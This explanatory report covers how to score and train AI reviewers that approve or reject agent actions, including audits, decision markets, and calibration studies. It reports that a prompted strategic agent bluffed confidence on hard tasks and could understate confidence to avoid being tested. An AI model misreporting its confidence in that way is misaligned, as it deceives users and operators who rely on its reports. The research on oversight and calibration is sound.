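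Agreement among experts can help decide which guesses about missing outcomes to trust. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in missing outcomes where experts decide consistently. They tested this in simulations based on a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if a worker decides to look into the call. Combining the experts' decisions with the observed outcomes performed best in every simulation except one where the method is known to fail. Expert agreement also doesn't rule out an error that all the experts make.

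Another drawback of expert labels is that a reviewer scored on them has an incentive to predict the experts' judgment rather than the outcome. If the experts object to every command that reads a password file, the reviewer scores best by giving all such commands almost no chance of being acceptable, even though some are harmless.

An operator can find out what a rejected command would have done by running it in a sandbox with a copy of the user's files. This works well for a deletion or a software installation, where any damage is visible in the copy. It works less well for emails and bank transfers, which take effect outside the sandbox, and many requests go to Codex's reviewer because they need something outside the sandbox. The test also shows only what the command does, so someone still has to judge whether the user would have wanted it.

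Carrying out a random share of the rejected actions gives the most direct evidence. It avoids both the expert's guess and the imperfect copy, but it's only defensible where the operator could tolerate or undo the worst result. If 900 of 1,000 rejections were right, carrying out 5% of them lets about 45 bad actions through. The share has to be random because an operator who carries out only the rejected actions that look harmless will conclude that the reviewer is too strict.

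These methods combine well. An operator can pick rejected actions at random and, instead of carrying them out, investigate each one thoroughly with a sandbox run and an expert. The calculations for a random audit are the same either way, as long as the investigation correctly establishes what the action would have done.

### Why an audited case counts 20 times

If the operator audits 5% of rejections, each audited one has to stand for 20. The correction is to divide its score by the probability of an audit:

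score for a rejection = Brier score / 0.05 if audited, 0 if not.

Consider a reviewer that honestly reports "reject, 80%". Its Brier score is 0.04 if the action was unacceptable and 0.64 if it was acceptable. With the correction these become 0.8 and 12.8, and the expected score is

0.05 × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 12.8) = 0.16,

exactly what it would be if the operator learned every outcome.

Without the correction, audits help little. Suppose reviewers must state a confidence of at least 50%, 5% of rejections are audited, and each audited rejection counts only once. "Reject, 50%" then has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. If the reviewer thinks the action is acceptable with probability p, an honest approval has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is lower only when p is above 98.7%. With the correction, the expected penalty for "reject, 50%" returns to 0.25, so the reviewer approves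 whenever it thinks the action is more likely than not to be acceptable.

The correction makes the score right on average but much noisier, since most rejections now score 0 and a few get very large scores. The table shows this for the reviewer that honestly reports "reject, 80%". The last column gives the number of rejections the operator needs to make the average score as precise as it would be with 100 rejections whose outcomes were known.

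| Audit rate | Weight of an audited case | Standard deviation of one score | Rejections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.24 | 100 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.62 | 678 |
| 5% | 20 | 1.28 | 2,844 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.88 | 14,400 |

Counts of mistakes are noisy too. If 100 of 1,000 rejections were wrong, a 5% audit will find about five of them, and multiplying by 20 gives the right answer on average. But the standard deviation of that estimate is 44, so an operator could easily conclude that 60 or 140 rejections were wrong.

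When every rejection has the same chance of an audit, a plain average over the audited cases is a little more precise than using the weights. The weights are needed when the chances differ, for instance if the operator audits 20% of rejected file edits and 1% of rejected network requests. The operator then has to record the chance that applied to each case at the time. Weighting can't correct for the absence of cases that had no chance of being audited.

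Rare rejections make the noise worse. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, 7 denials per 10,000 actions, auditing 5% of denials would cover only one for about every 29,000 actions. Labeling all the denials would make more sense.

### Why every option needs some chance of being tried

Economists arrived at the same correction through *decision markets*, in which experts forecast the outcome of each option before someone chooses one. Robin Hanson, who proposed these markets in 1999, suggested scoring the forecasts for the chosen option and cancelling the rest. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this gives experts a reason to misreport their forecasts.

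*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with the example of a company that must choose between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. A new expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. The company will choose the option that is forecast to be more likely to make a profit, and will pay the expert for improving on the current forecast for that option.

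If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because it didn't change the wind forecast. But if it corrects the solar forecast to 1/3 and falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for its correction. Nobody will catch the lie about wind, because the company won't build the wind farm.

Chen and colleagues prove that the only way to guarantee honest reports in a market is to give every option some chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an option that the company will never choose, they expect the same score from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both. If every option has some chance, the company can divide the score by the probability of choosing the option it took, as with the audits, and any strictly proper rule will then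 reward honesty.

Scoring an agent when some outcomes are never seen is like being an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the graded question's mark by that chance.

The chance of choosing each option can be tiny, and the experts only need to believe it exists. But it can't be zero, so the company must sometimes choose an option it thinks is worse, possibly the worst one. This is awkward for a reviewer of agents, because the operator can safely carry out a rejected file edit now and then, but not a rejected transfer of the company's funds, where it would most like an accurate probability. Sandboxes and expert investigations matter most for such actions, because they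 can reveal something about an action without carrying it out.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated learning agents that pool what they know through a decision market, using strictly proper decision scores. Another approach is to make forecasters compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that when two or more forecasters have scores that add up to zero, a decision-maker can take the option with the best forecast from any of them and still choose correctly. This holds in equilibrium, when each forecaster responds as well as possible to the others. An operator who used two copies of one model would have to check that they do compete.

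### What a reviewer will reveal without audits

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) conclude in *Decision Scoring Rules* that a decision-maker who always follows an expert's recommendation and never experiments can learn only two things from the expert: the best action and how much to expect to gain from it. Rewarding any other detail of the forecast gives the expert a reason to recommend a worse action.

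The Brier score can reward an expert for recommending a bad action. Suppose the best action could lead to any of several equally likely outcomes, while a bad action is certain to lead to one bad outcome. An expert scored on the accuracy of its forecast will recommend the bad action because its outcome is easier to predict. A reviewer does much the same when it reports "approve, 10%" on a command that would delete a database.

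Giving the expert a share in the result works, because the expert then gains when the decision-maker gains. Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets do this for a reviewer if every rejection scores 0. The operator then doesn't need to know what a rejected action would have done, so the targets need no correction when the operator sees only the outcomes of approved actions.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also let the expert choose how many shares to buy, at prices that rise with the number bought, which reveals how much it expects a share to be worth. A modified Brier score can similarly reveal an agent's confidence in the actions it approves. If a wrong approval is three times as bad as a wrong rejection, the threshold for approval is 0.75. To set this threshold, the score gives every rejection a fixed penalty of 0.1875, whether or not the rejection was correct. An approval receives its usual Brier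 score as a penalty, and the agent must state a confidence of at least 50%.

| Belief that the action is acceptable | Expected cost of an honest approval | Cost of rejecting | Better verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2100 | 0.1875 | reject |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | either |
| 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.1875 | approve |

The reviewer now uses the right threshold and states its true confidence in every approval. Approving with confidence c is equivalent to buying 2c − 1 shares that are each worth 1 point if the action is acceptable. At 50% the reviewer buys none. Below 50% it would hold a negative number of shares, which is a bet that the action it approves is unacceptable, so the form must not allow approvals with confidence below 50%.

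The fixed penalty gives a reviewer no incentive to report accurately how confident it is in a rejection, because "reject, 60%" and "reject, 99%" both receive a penalty of 0.1875. This is acceptable if the operator only wants good verdicts, but an operator who wants to know which rejections to reconsider needs audits.

### An agent that can avoid being tested

So far, the reviewer has had reason to care about the outcome only because it affects its score. An acting agent also has a stake in whether the action is approved, which gives it a reason to inflate its confidence even in a single scored decision. When decisions repeat, it also has a reputation to protect, and a rejection protects that reputation because no one sees how the action would have turned out.

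*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a user who faces two tasks in a row. For each task, an AI agent privately learns whether its chance of success is 85% (an easy task) or 15% (a hard one), and reports one of those two numbers to the user. She can do the task herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50, or pay the agent a fee of 0.10 to try. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. A finished task is worth 1 to her, so she should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

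The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, where a strategic agent cares only about its fees. She also doesn't know whether the agent is able. 80% of an able agent's tasks are easy, compared with 20% for an agent that isn't able. She sees the outcome of a task only if she delegates it.

Arghal and colleagues prove that a strategic agent never reports honestly in any equilibrium where the report matters. If it did, the user would attribute every failure after a confident report to bad luck. The agent could then lie without penalty, so it would lie.

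How often the agent lies depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it claims 85% confidence on every task. If one failure would end her trust, claiming 85% on a hard task earns the agent a fee now but carries an 85% chance of losing the next one. The agent always lies on hard tasks if the current fee is worth more to it than 85% of the next fee. If it values the next fee more than that, it still lies on a fraction of hard tasks. That fraction rises with the user's trust because a trusting user is more willing to excuse a failure.

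An agent may understate its confidence so that its action is rejected and never tested. Suppose it thinks it has a 65% chance of success, just above the user's threshold of 60%. If one failure would end the user's trust but a rejection wouldn't, reporting 55% gives up the current fee but removes a 35% risk of losing the next one. The agent gains from underreporting if the next fee is worth more than about three times as much to it as the current one. In the model of Arghal and colleagues, which allows only two reports, an agent that has a hard task and wants to avoid the test tells the truth.

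The model does allow one odd kind of under-reporting, in which a strategic agent reports 15% on every easy task. This benefits the agent only if the user trusts a low report at least as much as a high one. For her to do so, she must believe that fewer than half of agents are honest, and the agent must also report 85% on some hard tasks.

The researchers then used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, as the agent. They gave it the true chance of success, to rule out mistaken estimates, and tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the first fee. In 3,999 valid answers, the model claimed high confidence on 56.0% of hard tasks and 98.3% of easy ones.

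The 56% doesn't show how often a model would bluff unprompted, because the prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent and should maximize its payoff. The figure also includes cases where bluffing couldn't work, since in 36 of the 100 combinations the user trusted the agent so little that no report could have changed her decision. Where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on 71.6% of them. It seems to have been too pessimistic, since it predicted that the user would accept a confident report only 67.8% of the time, when she would always have accepted it.

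In a second experiment, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and gave its confidence in its answers twice, once when simply asked and once as a player in the game.

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

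The second row is the most worrying, because rescaling can't restore a distinction that the agent no longer makes. Arghal and colleagues estimate this loss by combining the reports from the first experiment with a simulated user. A user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. About 48 of those 68 points are lost however well she understands how the agent reports, but she can recover the other 20 or so by allowing for the bluffing. If every agent is strategic, a trusting user does worse than she would with no agent unless at least 64% of the agents are able.

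The simulated user never delegates a task just to see what happens. Arghal and colleagues note that a user who thought ahead would experiment, which would make it harder for an agent to protect its reputation by getting itself rejected.

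## Do people and language models adjust to the penalties they are told about?

Some people and language models adjust to the penalties they are told about, but many adjust in the wrong direction or not at all. A proper scoring rule leads to honest reports only if the reporter understands the rule and tries to get the best expected score. People who read the details of a rule often report probabilities too close to 50%. Many language models give the same answers whatever the penalty in the prompt. These findings apply to people and models that only read about the penalties, not to models trained with them.

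### Why a cautious person reports closer to 50%

Suppose an operator pays a human reviewer one dollar minus the Brier score for each action. The reviewer thinks an action is 80% likely to be acceptable. If she reports 80%, she gets $0.96 if the action is acceptable and $0.36 if it isn't, or $0.84 on average. Reporting 50% guarantees her $0.75. If she dislikes risk, she may report a number closer to 50% than she believes, accepting a slightly lower average in return for a smaller gap between the two payments.

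How far her report moves from her belief depends on how she values money. If she values a payment in proportion to its square root, her best report is about 0.74 when her belief is 0.8, and about 0.83 when it is 0.9. Winkler and Murphy analysed this effect in 1970. They also found that a person who enjoys risk reports more extreme probabilities, as Carvalho (2015) recounts in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*.

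An operator who knows how a reviewer values money can correct for it. In the example, the operator would pay the square of the original amount, which the reviewer's square-root valuation would turn back into the original score. But Carvalho shows that this correction fails if people also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones when they make choices. Under a standard formula for this distortion, set at a typical strength, a reviewer whose belief is 0.9 would report about 0.7.

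The operator may not need to know the reviewer's exact attitude to risk. Chambers, Healy and Lambert prove in *Dual Scoring* that knowing an upper limit on the reviewer's risk aversion is enough to design a rule that keeps misreports as small as the operator wants. Paying very little also helps, since few people mind risking a few cents, but it gives reviewers less reason to think carefully.

Economists often use a different solution, the *binarized scoring rule*, in which the score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize. With the Brier score, that chance is one minus the penalty. A reviewer with a belief of 0.8 has an 84% chance of winning if she reports 80%, 83% if she reports 70% and 75% if she reports 50%. Since she either wins the prize or doesn't, her attitude to risk no longer matters. As long as she prefers winning, she does best by reporting her true belief.

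### What people do when someone explains the rule

*Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) tested whether people report honestly under this rule. The participants knew the objective probability they had to report, so a wrong report couldn't come from a mistaken belief. When the researchers gave clear information about the incentives, error rates rose above 40%, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports were too close to the middle. People were most honest when the researchers withheld the numbers describing the incentives.

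Risk aversion is an unlikely explanation, because the rule was designed to make it irrelevant. Danz and colleagues suggest that people misperceive the incentives, and an example shows how they could. If a reviewer with a belief of 0.8 reports 70% instead of 80%, her chance of winning falls from 96% to 91% if the action is acceptable, and rises from 36% to 51% if it isn't. Losing 5 percentage points to gain 15 looks worthwhile to anyone who forgets that the loss is four times as likely as the gain. The misreport lowers her overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, so she would learn little from experience.

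In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), the same researchers also had people choose directly among the payoffs. Most didn't choose the option the theory predicts. Their later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the most popular ways of paying people to report their beliefs discourage truthful reports.

Reporting a probability slightly closer to 50% can change a decision. If the approval threshold is 75%, an action that a reviewer thinks is 80% likely to be acceptable fails if she reports 70%. These experiments suggest simply asking human reviewers for their honest probability, without showing them the payoff table.

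Karlsson and Lunander tried their continuous rule for marking exams on 126 statistics students, who got a 15-minute introduction and a table of all the penalties. The median student's average confidence was within one percentage point of the share of answers that were right. But students were typically overconfident when they stated high confidence and underconfident when they stated low confidence, so their reports were too extreme.

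The two results can both be right. Danz and colleagues' participants knew the correct probability, while the students had to judge their own knowledge. A student who says 90% and is right 75% of the time may be reporting an honest but mistaken belief. Misjudged confidence cost the median student about 1.1 points on a test with a median score of 4.5, and cost one student 42 points. (Karlsson and Lunander estimated these losses from at most 20 answers per student, so the individual figures are rough.)

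### Prizes and blame

The students also had a reason to aim for something other than the highest expected score. Karlsson and Lunander awarded course points by rank, with five going to the top fifth of the class, four to the next fifth, and so on.

Contests can reward overconfidence. Suppose 21 reviewers judge the same ten actions, each of which has an independent 90% chance of being acceptable, and the best Brier score wins a prize. If everyone honestly reports 90%, they all tie, and a random draw gives each a 1 in 21 chance of winning. If one reviewer instead reports 100% on every action, she beats the others whenever all ten actions are acceptable, which happens 35% of the time. Her expected Brier score is worse, at 0.10 instead of 0.09, but she is about seven times as likely to win. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) and, later, Witkowski and colleagues studied this incentive for competing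 forecasters to report extreme probabilities.

A developer who tests many candidate reviewers on a few cases and keeps the top scorer is running the same kind of contest. The winner may have been overconfident and lucky. More test cases reduce the advantage of overconfidence, because an overconfident reviewer is less likely to judge them all correctly.

People may also be blamed more for one kind of error than another, which gives them an incentive that the formal score doesn't include. Bickel and Kim (2008) found that The Weather Channel overforecast rain. A likely reason is that viewers get angrier about a picnic ruined by unexpected rain than about carrying an umbrella on a dry day. If a forecaster feels the Brier penalty three times as strongly when it rains, her best choice is to report a 25% chance of rain when she believes the chance is 10%. A human reviewer who expects to lose her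 job over one bad approval, but hears nothing about needless rejections, has a similar reason to understate the chance that an action is acceptable, even if her official score is proper.

### Models that ignore the price of a mistake

None of these motives obviously applies to a language model, which doesn't spend its points or fear for its job. It still has to infer what a penalty implies and act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models released in 2025, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2.

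The models earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and a wrong answer lost them a penalty stated in the prompt, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. They were also asked for their confidence. With a penalty of λ, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), by the same calculation that Kalai and colleagues use for their confidence targets. This threshold is 9% for a penalty of 0.1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. The prompt gave only the penalty, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves.

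They almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. Their average stated confidence also barely changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if they weren't confident enough, made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then calculated how each model would have scored if a simple program had made the decisions by comparing the model's stated confidence with the correct threshold. The table shows results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are average points divided by 1 + λ, so a model that always abstains gets 0 and one that is always wrong gets close to −1.

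| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score if decisions had followed its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.03 |

All ten models would have gained between 0.31 and 0.69. GPT-5-nano is the clearest case of a model not acting on its reported confidence. Its confidence averaged about 50%, yet it still answered when the penalty for a mistake was at least ten times the reward for a right answer.

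But none of the ten would have done better than a program that abstains on every question. (GPT-5-nano's score in the last column is slightly below zero before rounding.) The stated confidences were far too high on these questions, with calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85. Following them would have prevented much of the loss but would not have made the models useful at high penalties. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, most of the models were much better calibrated, and the gains averaged over all penalties were smaller, between 0.02 and 0.16.

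The prompt's wording may have made abstaining less likely, because a model could take the request for its "best answer" as an instruction to answer. The experiment is also weak evidence about flagship models released since then.

### Do models use their confidence at all?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They asked models factual questions with four options and measured confidence from the probability each model assigned to its chosen option. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.

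GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those where its earlier confidence was low. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or subject matter did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

To test cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of an open model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured how its activity differed between questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining and questions where that preference was weak. Adding this difference while the model read new questions lowered its abstention rate from 28.2% to as low as 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to as high as 66.5%.

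This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it is less certain that this something is confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the questions by how much the model preferred answering to abstaining, so the difference may partly represent a general readiness to answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of choosing the abstain option, which is close to the behaviour the shift is supposed to explain.

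The two studies are mostly compatible because they test different things. Kumaran and colleagues show that models tend to skip the questions they are least sure about. Wang and colleagues show that the cut-off for skipping hardly moves when the penalty for mistakes rises. A model that skipped every question below 77% confidence, whether a mistake lost it 1 point or 100, would be using its confidence but ignoring the penalty.

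The instructions also differed. In a final experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated percentage, so the models didn't have to work out a threshold from a penalty. Abstention rose as the stated percentage increased, though GPT-4o didn't apply the threshold accurately. At 80% confidence, it should have answered under any threshold below 80%, but it already abstained half the time when the stated threshold was 46%.

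The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. The prompt that first introduced the abstain option told models that "it's better to be safe than sorry" and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one. Llama 3.1 70B still abstained on only 4% of questions, and Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis. In the threshold experiment, Gemma hardly reacted to the instructions written for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. The study therefore shows that models can act on their confidence under suitable instructions, but Wang and colleagues' results show that an operator shouldn't expect them to do so under every reasonable prompt.

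### Loans, comments and reasoning

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies decisions closer to a reviewer's job and helps explain when models adjust to stated penalties. Eight models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers considered a Wikipedia comment toxic. Each model then chose between acting on its prediction and passing the case to a person. In most of the tests, the prompt also gave a rule of thumb for the case and its accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, so the model didn't have to judge its own reliability.

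When no costs were stated, the models differed widely in when they escalated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated how accurate a rule of thumb would have to be for each model to escalate half its cases. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B the estimate was above 100%, so they would probably escalate most cases even if the rule were always right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

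They then told two of the models that the penalty for acting on a wrong prediction was four times the penalty for escalating. With these penalties, a model should act only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often each model made the choice that this threshold requires.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
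| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the penalty helped Qwen only when the model could also reason at length before deciding. GPT-5-mini improved with either change and most with both. The rows without a stated penalty are only a baseline, since a model can't be expected to apply a 4:1 ratio it hasn't been told about. The reasoning runs used only 50 cases per condition, instead of 250.

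A lack of reasoning alone doesn't explain why Wang and colleagues' models failed to adjust, because at least four of the ten were reasoning models. A more likely explanation is that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju made the task easier. The prompt gave their models the probability of being right, and the models decided whether to escalate in a separate step after making the prediction. Wang and colleagues' models had to answer, judge their confidence and weigh the penalty in a single response.

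The prompt given to a reviewer of agents rarely includes the reviewer's own accuracy. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed that information, they inferred each model's apparent estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But in individual conditions it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments. A reviewer could be too strict with file deletions and too lenient with network requests while its overall rejection rate looks right.

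### When the decision moves and the probability doesn't

Decisions can also change for reasons unrelated to penalties, while the stated probability hardly changes. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. Each model could give a probability, search the web or decline because the question was unpredictable. Models gave a probability 6.5% of the time with no data and 54.0% of the time with a panel of real market indicators. The average distance of their probabilities from 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

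Aggarwal used a separate set of cryptocurrency questions to test whether the figures on the panel had to be correct to make models give a probability more often. Models gave one 24.5% of the time when they saw a few real figures, 37.6% when they saw a full panel of real figures, and 36.8% when every figure on the full panel came from the wrong date. Three Claude models accounted for most of the increase. Four other models never gave a probability, and three nearly always did.

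The models were less reckless than they appear from these numbers, because the prompt stated no penalty for answering and a forecast of 52% on an unpredictable question is reasonable. If only forecasts at least 15 points from 50% count as commitments, the commitment rate with the full panel of share data falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. The forecasts still scored slightly worse than always saying 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.250. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

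The study still identifies a risk for approval systems. If an acting agent attached an impressive but irrelevant test report to its request, the reviewer might approve the request instead of asking a person, with almost no change in its stated confidence, so a check of calibration alone could miss the problem. In Aggarwal's tests, asking models to first classify whether the question could be answered cut the 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough left it at 47.6%.

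Wording without any numbers can also change how a model expresses uncertainty. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* that praising caution made the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B hedge more and make fewer confident errors than praising competence did. They tested only one model and counted hedging phrases instead of asking for probabilities, so this doesn't show whether praise works better than a stated penalty.

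### Testing the verdict and the confidence separately

A stated penalty can change a reviewer's verdict, confidence, both or neither. Suppose a reviewer reports "approve, 70%" when both errors carry the same penalty. The operator then states that a false approval carries three times the penalty of a false rejection, which raises the approval threshold from 0.5 to 0.75.

| What changes | New report | Implied probability |
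|---|---|---|
| Only the verdict | reject, 30% | 0.70 |
| Only the probability | approve, 60% | 0.60 |
| Both | reject, 60% | 0.40 |
| Neither | approve, 70% | 0.70 |

"Reject, 30%" is the correct response, because the new costs don't change the chance that the action is acceptable.

"Reject, 60%" also gives the right verdict, but by distorting the probability. The same shift in odds would turn a belief of 0.9 into a report of 0.72, which is below the 0.75 threshold, so the reviewer would reject an action it should approve. A reviewer that doesn't react to the penalty is easier to work with, because its probability is as good as before and the operator can apply the threshold in code, as Wang and colleagues did with the confidences of their ten models.

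Existing studies don't show which response to stated penalties is most common. In Wang and colleagues' study, the models mostly changed neither their decisions nor their confidence. In the patch-review experiment by Kudum and colleagues, the stated penalties changed the probabilities that three of the four reviewers gave. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju saw decisions change but didn't ask for a probability afterwards, so the models may have changed only their decisions or their probabilities as well.

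An operator can test whether a reviewer adjusts by giving it the same actions under equal penalties and under a 3:1 ratio, and recording its verdicts and probabilities. Each prompt needs several runs because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Moving from equal penalties to 3:1 should not change the probabilities, and should change the verdicts only on actions with a probability between 0.5 and 0.75. Counting rejections isn't enough, because a reviewer that became stricter about everything, including actions it considers 95% safe, would also reject more.

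## What does training a model on such a score do to its reports?

Training on a well-built score makes a model's stated confidence much more accurate on the kind of task it trained on, usually with little loss of accuracy in its answers. The improvement is smaller on other tasks. A badly built score can teach the model to give wrong answers even when it could give correct ones. Most of the evidence comes from small models that answer questions, not from reviewers that approve or reject actions.

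### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-reward responses more likely. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which has the model respond to the same prompt several times and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The stated confidence is part of the response, so training changes it the same way it changes the answer.

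Suppose a reviewer keeps seeing a kind of command that is acceptable 70% of the time. The reviewer sometimes reports "approve, 95%" and sometimes "approve, 70%". The reward is one point for a correct verdict minus the Brier score.

| Report | If acceptable | If unacceptable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve, 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.4275 |
| approve, 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |

Most cases push the reviewer's reported confidence slightly towards 95%. The rarer cases push it down much harder, so over many commands it settles at 70%.

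Training pushes the reviewer towards the report with the highest expected reward, even if the developer never intended that report. The reviewer doesn't need to know the scoring rule or work out what it implies, unlike people and models that only read about a penalty. It may still not learn to give that report, for instance if the model is too small to tell the cases apart.

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it does not reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. In practice, models trained this way become more confident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence grew even though it solved more problems.

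### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues call training on correctness plus Brier *RLCR*, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where a model has to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to give the model good reason to be unsure. Then they tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions about trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

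| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone had an ECE equal to its error rate, as it would if it claimed certainty every time. Its confidence was also no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

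Much of RLCR's gain on HotpotQA comes from learning how often the model is right overall. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but assigning 62% confidence to every answer would score about 0.235. The rest of the gain comes from resolution, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

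On unfamiliar questions, an ECE of 0.21 is still too high for a gate with a threshold of 0.75. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems had similar effects. Compared with training on correctness alone, RLCR cut the ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged (72.7% against 72.9%). On other subjects, it cut the ECE from 0.49 to 0.25 but slightly lowered accuracy. A separate classifier, trained to judge the first model's answers, was equally well calibrated on mathematics and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it requires running a second large model.

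RLCR also asks the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number, and this step alone could have caused the improvement. In tests by Damani and colleagues on HotpotQA, however, most of the improvement came from the reward. Giving the same instructions to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

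### Averaging over confidence targets

Another way to train honest confidence starts from the targets of Kalai and colleagues. For a target t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried training a model on this score directly, with a random target and the scoring rule given in each prompt.

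In preliminary runs, Wu and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct with penalties that depended on a target stated in the prompt, but this failed. The model declined to answer about equally often whatever the target was, and it declined too often even at a target of 0, where a wrong answer carried no penalty. Models often ignore penalties that are only described in the prompt, and training on the penalties didn't fix that here. Wu and colleagues think the changing targets made the training signal too noisy.

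Their second approach takes the decision away from the model. The model always answers and states a confidence p, and a program abstains on its behalf whenever p is below the target. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. Answering is still worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t, but no penalty is larger than 1. The program answers for all targets below p and abstains for all those above it, so averaging over targets from 0 to 1 gives

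right answer: p + (p − p²) = 2p − p²

wrong answer: −p + (p − p²) = −p².

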